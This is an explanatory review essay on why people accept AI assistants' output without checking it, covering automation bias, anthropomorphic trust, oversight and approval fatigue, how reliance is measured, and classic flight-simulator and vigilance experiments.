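# Why people accept AI output without checking it: automation bias, trust in humanlike systems and oversight fatigue

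## Three reasons people stop checking, and how each is measured

AI assistants answer questions, draft documents, run commands and store facts about their users. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text. Their output is often right but sometimes wrong, and the wrong output usually reads just as fluently. Users often don't check it, and three areas of research address why. Research on automation, which began with cockpits and control rooms, covers deference to automated advice. Research on humanlike machines covers the apparent character of the adviser, and research on vigilance covers the state of the person who is supposed to check.

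Suppose a tenant who plans to move out asks an assistant how much notice the landlord needs. The assistant has a memory, which means it stores facts about a user or past conversations and uses them later. It replies that the lease requires 30 days, as the tenant mentioned in March, but the lease actually requires 60. The tenant has the lease in a drawer but doesn't check it, gives 30 days' notice and owes an extra month's rent.

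The tenant may have taken the reply as a substitute for reading the lease, because a stored fact with a month attached looks like the result of a lookup, and people expect computers to be good at lookups. Or the assistant may have come to seem like an attentive friend. For months it had asked after the tenant's sister and got the cat's name right, so the tenant may have assumed it had the lease right too. Or the tenant may not have checked because the reply was the fortieth item on a moving checklist, late at night, and the first thirty-nine had been fine. The tenant's own memory could make any of these worse. "30 days" may have sounded familiar only because the assistant had given the same wrong figure a week earlier. That would be a failure of source memory, which is psychologists' term for a person's memory of where a piece of information came from.

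### Deference, character and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on a system's wrong advice, as the tenant did, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The tenant would have made an omission error if the assistant had left the notice period off a list of moving deadlines and the tenant had never thought of it. Omission errors are harder to notice afterwards because there is no false statement to point to.

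*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University policy brief, defines automation bias more broadly, as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Over-reliance is by definition a mistake, but under the narrower definition a person can have the bias for years without harm, as long as the system keeps being right.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Nobody can check everything, so skipping a check is not always a mistake. Suppose the assistant gets one stored fact in a hundred wrong, and an error about the lease would cost the tenant $1,500 in rent. Skipping the lease check saves two minutes but costs $15 on average, so it is probably complacent. Skipping a check on the cat's name isn't, because an error there would do little harm.

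Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat them as different manifestations of the same underlying phenomena, with attention central to both. But a complacent operator does not look at the gauges, whereas one with automation bias may look at them, see that they contradict the computer, and go with the computer anyway.

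Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to a system. Anthropomorphic trust is trust based on those traits instead of on a record of correct answers. Automation bias doesn't require anthropomorphism. Pilots defer to an engine warning light, for example, even though it has no personality. A pleasant character also doesn't automatically give a system more influence. In an experiment with a warm, personalised assistant, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust separately, and only trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people relied on its advice.

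Oversight fatigue is a decline in how well people check work when the reviewing is long, repetitive or heavy. Two older findings help explain it. The vigilance decrement is the fall in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch, and habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning. A common modern setting is the permission prompt, where a coding agent asks its user to approve a command before running it. Fatigue in this setting is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving.

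Tired reviewers may stop checking even if they don't trust the system. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) had people do surveillance with several unmanned aircraft and an automated aid. On the more demanding task, accuracy fell as the session went on, especially when the aid was unreliable. Dependence on the aid also fell, but it should have risen if fatigue were only growing deference.

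### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting its output or acting on it. Verification means comparing the output with evidence from another source. For example, a person can verify an assistant's claim about a lease by reading the lease, but not by asking the assistant whether it is sure, however confidently it answers.

Researchers have often measured how much people trust a system and drawn conclusions about whether they check its output. A typical trust questionnaire, such as the one in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), has participants rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree with statements like "I can trust the system" and "The system is dependable". None of its twelve items covers whether the participant checked anything. An accountant could give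 the top score to every favourable item and still check each figure because the job requires it. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway, partly because it was available when other help wasn't ("If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option").

Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperTrail* that a more detailed interface lowered people's trust but barely changed their reliance. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration papers. For one draft, they used an ordinary interface that linked passages to their sources. For the other, they used one that split the AI's answers into separate claims and marked which claims the papers supported and which the answers had left out. Average trust, on a 7-point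 scale, was 4.22 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with the detailed one. Reliance, measured by how much of the AI draft survived into the final text, averaged 0.73 and 0.75, where 1 meant no edits. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small change in editing. The reliance score also doesn't show whether people checked the draft, because someone who checks every sentence and finds nothing wrong still scores 1.

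*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and about 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The correlation between the two was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. This counts against a strong form of the common assumption that people check less the more they trust. But trust and checking were each measured with one survey item, and checking was self-reported. Most respondents were also students, many of them in technical subjects.

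Self-reports of checking have a serious weakness, because they may not match what people do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify LLM output, and 51% said they do so selectively. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded mouse activity while 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even on the system where students engaged most, the click rate on references was about 12%, while satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample was very small, and some students may have already known the answers, but they had been explicitly told to assess accuracy, which most users are not. Larger experiments can also record checking behavior. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used interaction logs to count how often participants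 followed the model's links or ran an independent internet search.

Designers often aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Behavioural measures are still necessary when trust is calibrated, because a person may know that an assistant is right nine times in ten without knowing which answers are wrong.

### Follow rates, baselines and planted errors

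The basic behavioural measure is the follow rate, the share of cases in which a person adopts the system's answer. It is of little use unless it is calculated separately for right and wrong answers. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Someone who follows 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones is not telling them apart. If both rates fell to 50%, there would be less overreliance, but the person would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

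Many experiments report figures that don't show whether people were right to rely on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported one such figure, how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported another, how often people switched to its answer.

Even a follow rate on wrong answers can mislead, because people make mistakes without help. Suppose a person ends up with an assistant's wrong answer on 12 of 20 questions, and similar people working alone get 6 of the same 20 wrong. The advice then accounts for only six extra errors. Showing that wrong advice made people worse therefore requires an unaided baseline, which is how well people do the same task with no AI. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, recorded that in flight-simulator work in the 1990s, people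 with an automated aid missed 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while people with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

A different solution is to have each person answer before seeing the AI's advice. The experimenter can then look only at the informative cases, measuring how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used some version of this two-step design. However, hardly anyone writes down their own answer before asking a chatbot. People who have just committed to an answer may well scrutinise advice more than they would at home, so these experiments could understate overreliance in ordinary use.

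People reviewing an AI agent's actions need to catch dangerous actions rather than wrong answers, and the usual statistic is their approval rate. Suppose Ana and Ben each review the same 1,000 permission prompts, 10 of which are dangerous, and each approves 970 and blocks 30. Ana blocks all 10 dangerous prompts and 20 harmless ones. Ben blocks 30 at random, so each prompt has a 3% chance of being blocked. He catches an average of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 dangerous prompts, and about 74% of the time he catches none.

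| Reviewer | Approves, of all 1,000 | Approves, of 990 harmless | Approves, of 10 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 970 (97%) | 970 (98%) | 0 (0%) |
| Ben, on average | 970 (97%) | 960.3 (97%) | 9.7 (97%) |

We can distinguish Ana from Ben by the last column but not by the approval rate. Filling in that column requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, and in real work that information often arrives too late or never. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

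Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of figure. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click reflexively, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But plans may give people more to disagree with, and Ana would also approve 97% of prompts. A test provides stronger evidence. Experimenters replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked it. Ben would have blocked 3%, so the testers were probably not clicking entirely at random. A firm answer would also need their rate of blocking harmless prompts, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every planted error too.

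Real errors may be rare, and experimenters who plant many of them to get enough data teach participants to expect errors. Planting only one error per person avoids this, but then experimenters learn about the group and almost nothing about any individual in it.

These measures can also help separate the three causes if the experimenter changes one thing at a time. To isolate deference, the experimenter compares people who get the advice with people who do not. To isolate the effect of character, the experimenter keeps the substance of the advice the same, changes only how human the adviser seems, and compares how often people follow the advice. To test for fatigue, the experimenter plants the same error early for some people and late for others. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop that fatigue would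 produce. However, each tester met only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

### Where the ideas come from

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over control and the human operator stayed on to watch. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and that operators will monitor poorly once a system has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also did not favour raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The most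 serious irony she described is that the plant installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must then check that it is doing the job properly, which she called "an impossible task".

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how people use automated aids in simulated flight, introduced the term "automation bias" in the following decade. Skitka defined omission and commission errors in nearly the terms researchers still use. Her definition of a commission error covered both following the aid without looking at the other instruments and following it after those instruments had contradicted it.

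## Theories of why checking stops

Skitka's definition covers two kinds of commission error. A pilot may follow the computer without ever looking at the other instruments, or may look at them and follow the computer anyway. A theory of why checking stops has to explain both why the first pilot stopped looking and why looking made no difference to the second, and few theories do both well.

### Attention and uneventful experience

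In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. In their account, people start out more or less inclined to leave a system alone, depending on their attitude to machines and how reliable this one has been. When they get busy with manual tasks and the automated one seems to be going fine, they shift their attention to the manual tasks. They then look at the raw information less often, or look at it without taking it in. If the system is wrong at that moment, they make an omission or commission error.

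Because the system is usually right, skipping checks reinforces itself. When a skipped check does no harm, it seems to have been unnecessary, so the person becomes a little more willing to skip the next one. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but a reliable system produces few failures, and a person who has stopped checking notices even fewer. A clerk who reads one invoice in ten and never hears of a mistake will come to think that one in ten is enough, and may then read only one in twenty.

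Under this theory, complacency arises when manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one, so a person with nothing else to do should keep checking. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on scans and reading electrocardiograms.

So competing tasks aren't necessary. Attention might still be the cause, since people can stop attending to a single scan, but the theory doesn't explain much if any error can be put down to wandering attention. Researchers can make it testable by measuring attention separately, for instance by recording eye movements. If people who followed wrong advice had looked at the contrary evidence for as long as people who rejected it, and could say afterwards what it was, attention would not explain the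 difference between them. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey themselves found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors disregard what they have seen or just give it too little weight.

### When a check is worth its cost

Another approach treats skipping a check as a choice. Checking an output pays, on average, when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the time or effort the check takes. Suppose checking a figure takes 2 minutes and catches half of all errors, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if p × 0.5 × 60 is more than 2, which means p must be above about 6.7%. If the AI gets one figure in twenty wrong, a person who only wants to save time does better not to check.

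Users rarely know the error rate p, so they estimate it from experience. A user with no idea of p might start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n correct outputs in a row, this user's estimate of p is 1/(n + 2). The estimate falls to 6.7%, or 1 in 15, after 13 correct outputs, and from then on checking no longer seems worthwhile. If a missed error loses the user 600 minutes instead of 60, the threshold for p is 0.67%, which the estimate reaches after 148 correct outputs.

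Someone using an assistant at work could get 13 good answers in a morning, but they are weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a formula to AI drafts that requires 44 error-free outputs for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6.7%. The inequality also leaves out that checking teaches the user how far to trust later outputs, so a user who thinks ahead would check somewhat more than 13 answers before stopping.

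A more serious problem is that the user has seen 13 outputs in which no error was found, but some may still be wrong, because these checks miss half of all errors. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time. Each check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes and takes 2, so the user should keep checking. But the user finds errors in only 5% of outputs. Someone who takes 5% to be the error rate will expect a check to save only 1.5 minutes, and will stop. More checks won't correct this estimate, because they will also find errors in about 5% of outputs. With these numbers, a user who counts undetected errors as correct outputs will eventually stop checking any AI whose true error rate is between 6.7% and 13.3%, even though checking would save time.

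The user's estimate of the error rate becomes less accurate once checking stops, because the user now notices only obvious errors and may count every other output as a success. After 100 outputs with no visible error, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%, although the AI is still wrong 10% of the time. A more careful user would not count unchecked outputs and would give less weight to a clean check, since it might have missed an error. That user needs about twice as many clean checks before stopping.

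| Loss from a missed error | Error rate at which checking breaks even | Clean checks before stopping, if the user assumes nothing was missed | Clean checks before stopping, if the user allows for missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6.7% | 13 | 28 |
| 600 minutes | 0.67% | 148 | 298 |

Users could in principle learn from the losses that missed errors cause, but those losses may come months later, fall on somebody else, or never be traced to the AI. Sometimes the user's decision also determines whether they find out if the AI was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* is a mathematical study of someone who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only if they choose to act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, doesn't find out what it would have shown. Under some conditions, the supervisor never determines whether the machine is better than they are,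 and regularly overrules it. The supervisor can also become wrongly convinced that the machine is better.

In the inequality, a person either checks or doesn't. Lijo lets the worker decide how many minutes to spend. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the AI's error rate will check just enough to let through errors in 0.85% of drafts, however bad the AI is. So if the AI improves from 20% wrong to 5% wrong, the worker finishes sooner but the finished work has as many errors as before. An experimenter could test this prediction by giving people who know the error rates a series of better and better assistants and auditing what they hand in.

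Lijo also uses the model to estimate the time lost to misplaced trust. A worker who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true rate spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. This assumes the AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time. A worker who thinks the error rate is ten times its true rate loses only about 7 minutes. So far Lijo has tested the model only on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

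Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss L. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker and an employer who bear different consequences. Suppose a missed error takes up 600 minutes of the firm's time but leads only to a 10-minute awkward conversation for the worker. If a 2-minute check catches half of errors, the firm wants checking whenever p is above 0.67%, but the worker wants it only above 40%. Even a worker who understood the AI perfectly could let nearly everything through. Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in people's ability to spot errors can determine whether they do a task themselves or hand it over entirely, so oversight could drop suddenly as skill gradually declines.

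If checking is a choice of this kind, people should check more when the reward for being right goes up or when checking gets easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes, where people could about as easily have solved the maze themselves. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, especially when they were easier to follow. Larger payments for correct answers reduced it too. These results support the theory, since any of them could have gone the other way. But people can respond to effort and reward in the right direction and still check far too little, so the studies leave open whether people's estimates of p and d are any good.

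### Does a chatbot amount to a third system of thinking?

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). On a dual-process account of automation bias, a machine's answer, like a hunch, comes quickly and seems good enough, so the person never starts the slower thinking that would test it. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues held a view of this kind, that people use the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. The group thought limited attention and effort mattered more.

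The dual-process theory resembles the cost-benefit theory in that both assume people save effort, but they differ on what prompts a person to check. Under the cost-benefit theory, higher stakes should prompt checking. Under the dual-process theory, people start to think harder when they notice a conflict or feel unsure, so they should check an odd-looking answer even when the stakes are low and accept a smooth wrong answer even when the stakes are high. An experiment that varied the stakes and the oddness of the answer separately could show which matters more.

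Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose adding a System 3, the AI itself. In cognitive offloading, one of several routes they describe from a question to an answer, a person hands over part of the work but still reasons about the result. Nave's example (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) is a calculator, which does the sum while the person's own reasoning "stays in charge". In cognitive surrender, another of these routes, the person barely thinks about the question and adopts the AI's answer as their own without checking it.

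It is unclear whether surrender is anything more than automation bias. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on AI. The difference seems small, because automation bias was already understood as a disposition to use a shortcut instead of looking for information, with the errors as its symptoms. Shaw and Nave's central result doesn't separate the two either. In their experiments, people with access to a chatbot did better than unaided people when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Automation bias would produce that pattern, and so would a sensible decision not to spend much effort on a puzzle. To show that surrender had occurred, we'd need evidence that people stopped deliberating. If those who adopted wrong answers had worked on the problem for as long as unaided people, and could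 give their own reasons for the answer, they would have been persuaded rather than have surrendered.

The idea of surrender does add something in tasks with no instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contrary evidence as part of what automation bias means, and in a cockpit, instruments such as the altimeter can provide it. When someone asks a chatbot to solve a logic puzzle, the only contrary evidence is the reasoning the person could have done, and surrender describes the failure to do it. Shaw and Nave also predict that people will feel surer of an answer they adopt, even when it is wrong, as though they had worked it out themselves. Standard definitions of automation bias don't mention this added confidence, which would give people less reason to check.

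The case for calling AI a "system" alongside Systems 1 and 2 is weaker, because those are ways in which one person thinks, while a chatbot is a source of answers, like a colleague or an encyclopedia. Shaw and Nave reply that AI is interactive and takes an active part in reasoning, but a colleague can do both. The account of surrender would be just as good without calling AI a system.

### Social rules and the attribution of mind

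Two other theories concern machines that seem human, and they disagree about what the user has to believe.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers automatically. A machine that uses words, responds to what a person says and fills a role such as tutor gives enough social cues to trigger these rules, even in people who know it has no feelings. In one experiment, people rated a computer more highly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, as they might to spare a person's feelings. They denied doing this. On this theory the response is a habit, so it shouldn't depend on what users believe about machines.

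In *On Seeing Human*, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) propose that people attribute more human traits to a thing when they know little about how it works, when they want to predict or control it, and when they want company. Lack of knowledge matters because people reason about unfamiliar things from what they know best, which is other people. The theory therefore predicts that lonely users will attribute more humanity to the same chatbot than other users will, and that engineers who understand how it works will attribute less.

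Both theories describe how people see machines, and neither alone implies that anyone will stop checking. Politeness may be one link. If it feels rude to look up a friend's claim in front of them, checking a friendly assistant's claim may feel rude too, which would raise c, the burden of a check. Users who attribute knowledge to an assistant may also expect fewer mistakes, which would lower their estimate of p. These links are separate, since someone may see a chatbot as friendly but not knowledgeable. The evidence for the second link is partly correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people who attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI relied on it more, but notes that the study doesn't establish that the attribution caused the reliance.

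Other evidence suggests the opposite, that people defer to machines because they are machines. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues in which 84 students read identical reasoning and judged it more objective and rational when it supposedly came from a computer than from a human adviser. They also describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who had themselves judged that the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated after receiving advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

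Making an assistant seem more human could reduce deference if it makes people see the assistant as fallible, as people are. The simple theory that human cues increase trust, and that trust reduces checking, would then be wrong. LLM assistants complicate this further because users may credit the same assistant with a computer's accuracy and a friend's good intentions.

### Exhaustion or boredom

The vigilance decrement has two main explanations. According to resource depletion theories, sustained attention is hard work that uses up a limited mental supply faster than it recovers. According to underload theories, the work is too dull to hold attention, so the watcher's mind wanders and misses a rare signal.

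The depletion explanation predicts a steeper decline when the work is harder, while the boredom explanation predicts a smaller one, because harder or more varied work should hold attention better. Wohleber and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell over time on the more demanding of two surveillance tasks fits depletion better. But some ways of making a task harder only make it more tedious. Some theorists combine the two ideas, proposing that the supply of attention stays the same but people gradually lose the ability to keep it on the task, so more of it goes to daydreams.

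Which explanation is right matters to designers because the remedies differ. An overworked reviewer of permission prompts needs shorter sessions and fewer prompts. More engaging work might help a bored reviewer, and removing the few interesting decisions might make that reviewer do worse.

A third possibility is that the reviewer, without being tired or bored, has learned that dangerous commands are rare and become more reluctant to block anything. In terms of the checking inequality, this is a response to a lower p. Suppose a reviewer blocks 8 of 10 dangerous commands and 10 of 100 harmless ones early in a session, but only 5 of 10 dangerous ones later. If the reviewer still blocks 10 of 100 harmless ones, their ability to tell the two kinds apart has declined. If they now block only 2 of 100, that ability has hardly changed, and they have just become more reluctant to block. The fall in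 detection is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

### When is deference a bias?

The checking inequality implies that accepting AI output unchecked is sometimes reasonable. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is statistically better than its user. Philosophers disagree about how much unchecked acceptance is reasonable.

Jovchevski and colleagues would say that the pilot who never looks shows weak automation bias, and that the pilot who looks and follows the computer anyway shows strong automation bias. They regard weak automation bias as a kind of negligence, at least when the stakes are high. Strong automation bias involves deference, meaning that people treat the system's judgement as more credible than their own simply because the system made it. They don't blame people for missing evidence they couldn't practically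 have reached, or for an unreasonable workload. They also exclude deference that comes from institutional pressure. For example, in a survey they cite, some Canadian judges and lawyers doubted risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because it was professionally safer.

Their example of strong automation bias is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues with 28 pathology experts. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, an expert dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. The switch made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. A reviewer of the philosophers' paper objected that the switches might all have been rational. An expert who is unsure and has seen the AI do well has good reason to follow it, and the experiment didn't control for how sure the experts were. If such cases are excluded, strong automation bias covers only people who are confident that the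 system is wrong and follow it anyway, and the reviewer doubted that such people exist.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether someone trusts a system too much depends on how good the system is, not on the person's confidence. They also imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes, but accepts the rating because the AI has generally done well. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer felt.

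We agree that the loan officer is at fault, but the case supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The officer ignored a specific reason to think the AI unreliable about this applicant, and would be equally at fault if the applicant later defaulted and the AI turned out to be right. An expert who has no such reason may do best to defer. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of its disagreements with an expert, and the expert can't tell which ones. Deferring every time leads to 40 wrong answers in 100 disagreements, while never deferring leads to 60. The 40 wrong answers aren't evidence of bias, because the expert had no better policy. Rosbach's figures don't settle the matter either, since chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29.

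A more promising test, which Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest, is whether trust responds to evidence over time. A person can reasonably keep trusting a good system after one mistake, but someone who repeatedly abandons correct judgements for the system's wrong ones without trusting it less is no longer learning. This test works only if people find out about the mistakes. The user who stopped checking after finding no errors in 13 outputs did respond to the evidence, but wrongly counted undetected errors as successes. This was a mistake in reasoning rather than blind faith in machines, and telling the user how many errors their checks miss would help more than telling them to be more sceptical.

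Jovchevski and colleagues make another argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. They say institutions keep a human involved in decisions that could gravely harm someone so that a person weighs the particular case. An official who says "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" gives a reason to trust the system but says nothing about the person affected. They accept that deference may be rational when a system is much better than people at something people can't verify. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist reread every scan that an AI has read. If the AI is the better reader, a radiologist who always defers to it might make fewer errors than one who sometimes overrules it, but the hospital would not be getting the second opinion it pays for.

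## Early laboratory experiments: automated aids and long watches

Decades before LLM assistants, researchers counted what people missed with and without a machine's help. The machines were simple, and the experimenters knew every right answer and could count errors exactly.

### Students with an imperfect aid

The flight-simulator figures in Skitka's report to NASA come from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another button whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong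 instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than the unaided students did. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and 46% followed five or six.

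The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer right on the 12 that it didn't. But the students would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the other 88.

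The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors. They guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, despite believing that the aid was wrong almost one time in five. Telling them its true reliability could even have led to more errors.

Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more commission errors (a correlation of .66). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer (−.44). Skitka describes this second result in reverse, as though students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but students had rated how often it failed. The causation is unclear, because a student who keeps checking the gauges will also notice more of the aid's failures.

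In a follow-up with the same kind of aid, Skitka found no significant difference in either type of error between 48 students who worked alone and 96 who worked in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. However, the second student in each pair also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might have been more useful.

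### Pilots and the cues they remembered

These students had practised for ten minutes and took part for course credit. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false warning of an engine fire. The engine's other instruments didn't support the warning, but pilots shut the engine down anyway. So professional training doesn't make people immune to automation bias, although shutting down a simulated engine has no real consequences.

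Mosier and colleagues report that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared when they explained their decisions afterwards. For example, a pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire warning may sincerely say that other instruments showed a fire too.

This makes it harder to find out why people make these errors. A pilot who never looked at the other instruments and a pilot who looked but saw what they expected could give the same account. Researchers can't distinguish the two from interviews alone, so they need a record of what people looked at. The same caution applies to the experiment's finding that pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, to the extent that it relies on pilots' self-reports.

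### Steady and changing reliability

An aid's record over time also affects how well people watch it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low throughout for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

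After about 20 minutes, people using a routine whose reliability was constant were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed. For some of them that reliability was constantly low, so a predictable record, as well as a good one, may make people stop watching. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people detected them very efficiently, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied.

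That last result is the best early support for the theory that complacency arises when other work competes for attention. The theory doesn't hold everywhere, since Lyell and Coiera's review later found automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans. One possible reason is that anyone who looks at a gauge can see a malfunction, whereas a person can study a scan and still not know whether the computer is right.

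### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several jobs can't watch everything, so even one who divides their attention as well as possible will miss things. To call an operator complacent, an experimenter would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

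In the students' simulator, a gauge that went into the red stayed there for ten seconds and then reset itself. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss half of these events. If looking more often would ruin the tracking, a glance every 20 seconds might be the best policy despite the misses.

The objection is a fair one against experiments that report only how many failures people detected. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people with a steady routine could have caught more, but that alone doesn't show that they should have. The objection is weaker against the experiment with students. The unaided group caught nearly all of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups. The aided students could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at their other work, so it seems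 reasonable to call them complacent.

### Watching a clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar for faint blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, the crews were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

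In a test that Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. About 12 times each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

The fall wasn't permanent. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a version in which people took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour and then did as well as before. In another, people waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because other attempts to make people more attentive failed. For example, Mackworth told some people to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a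 danger zone, but this made no difference.

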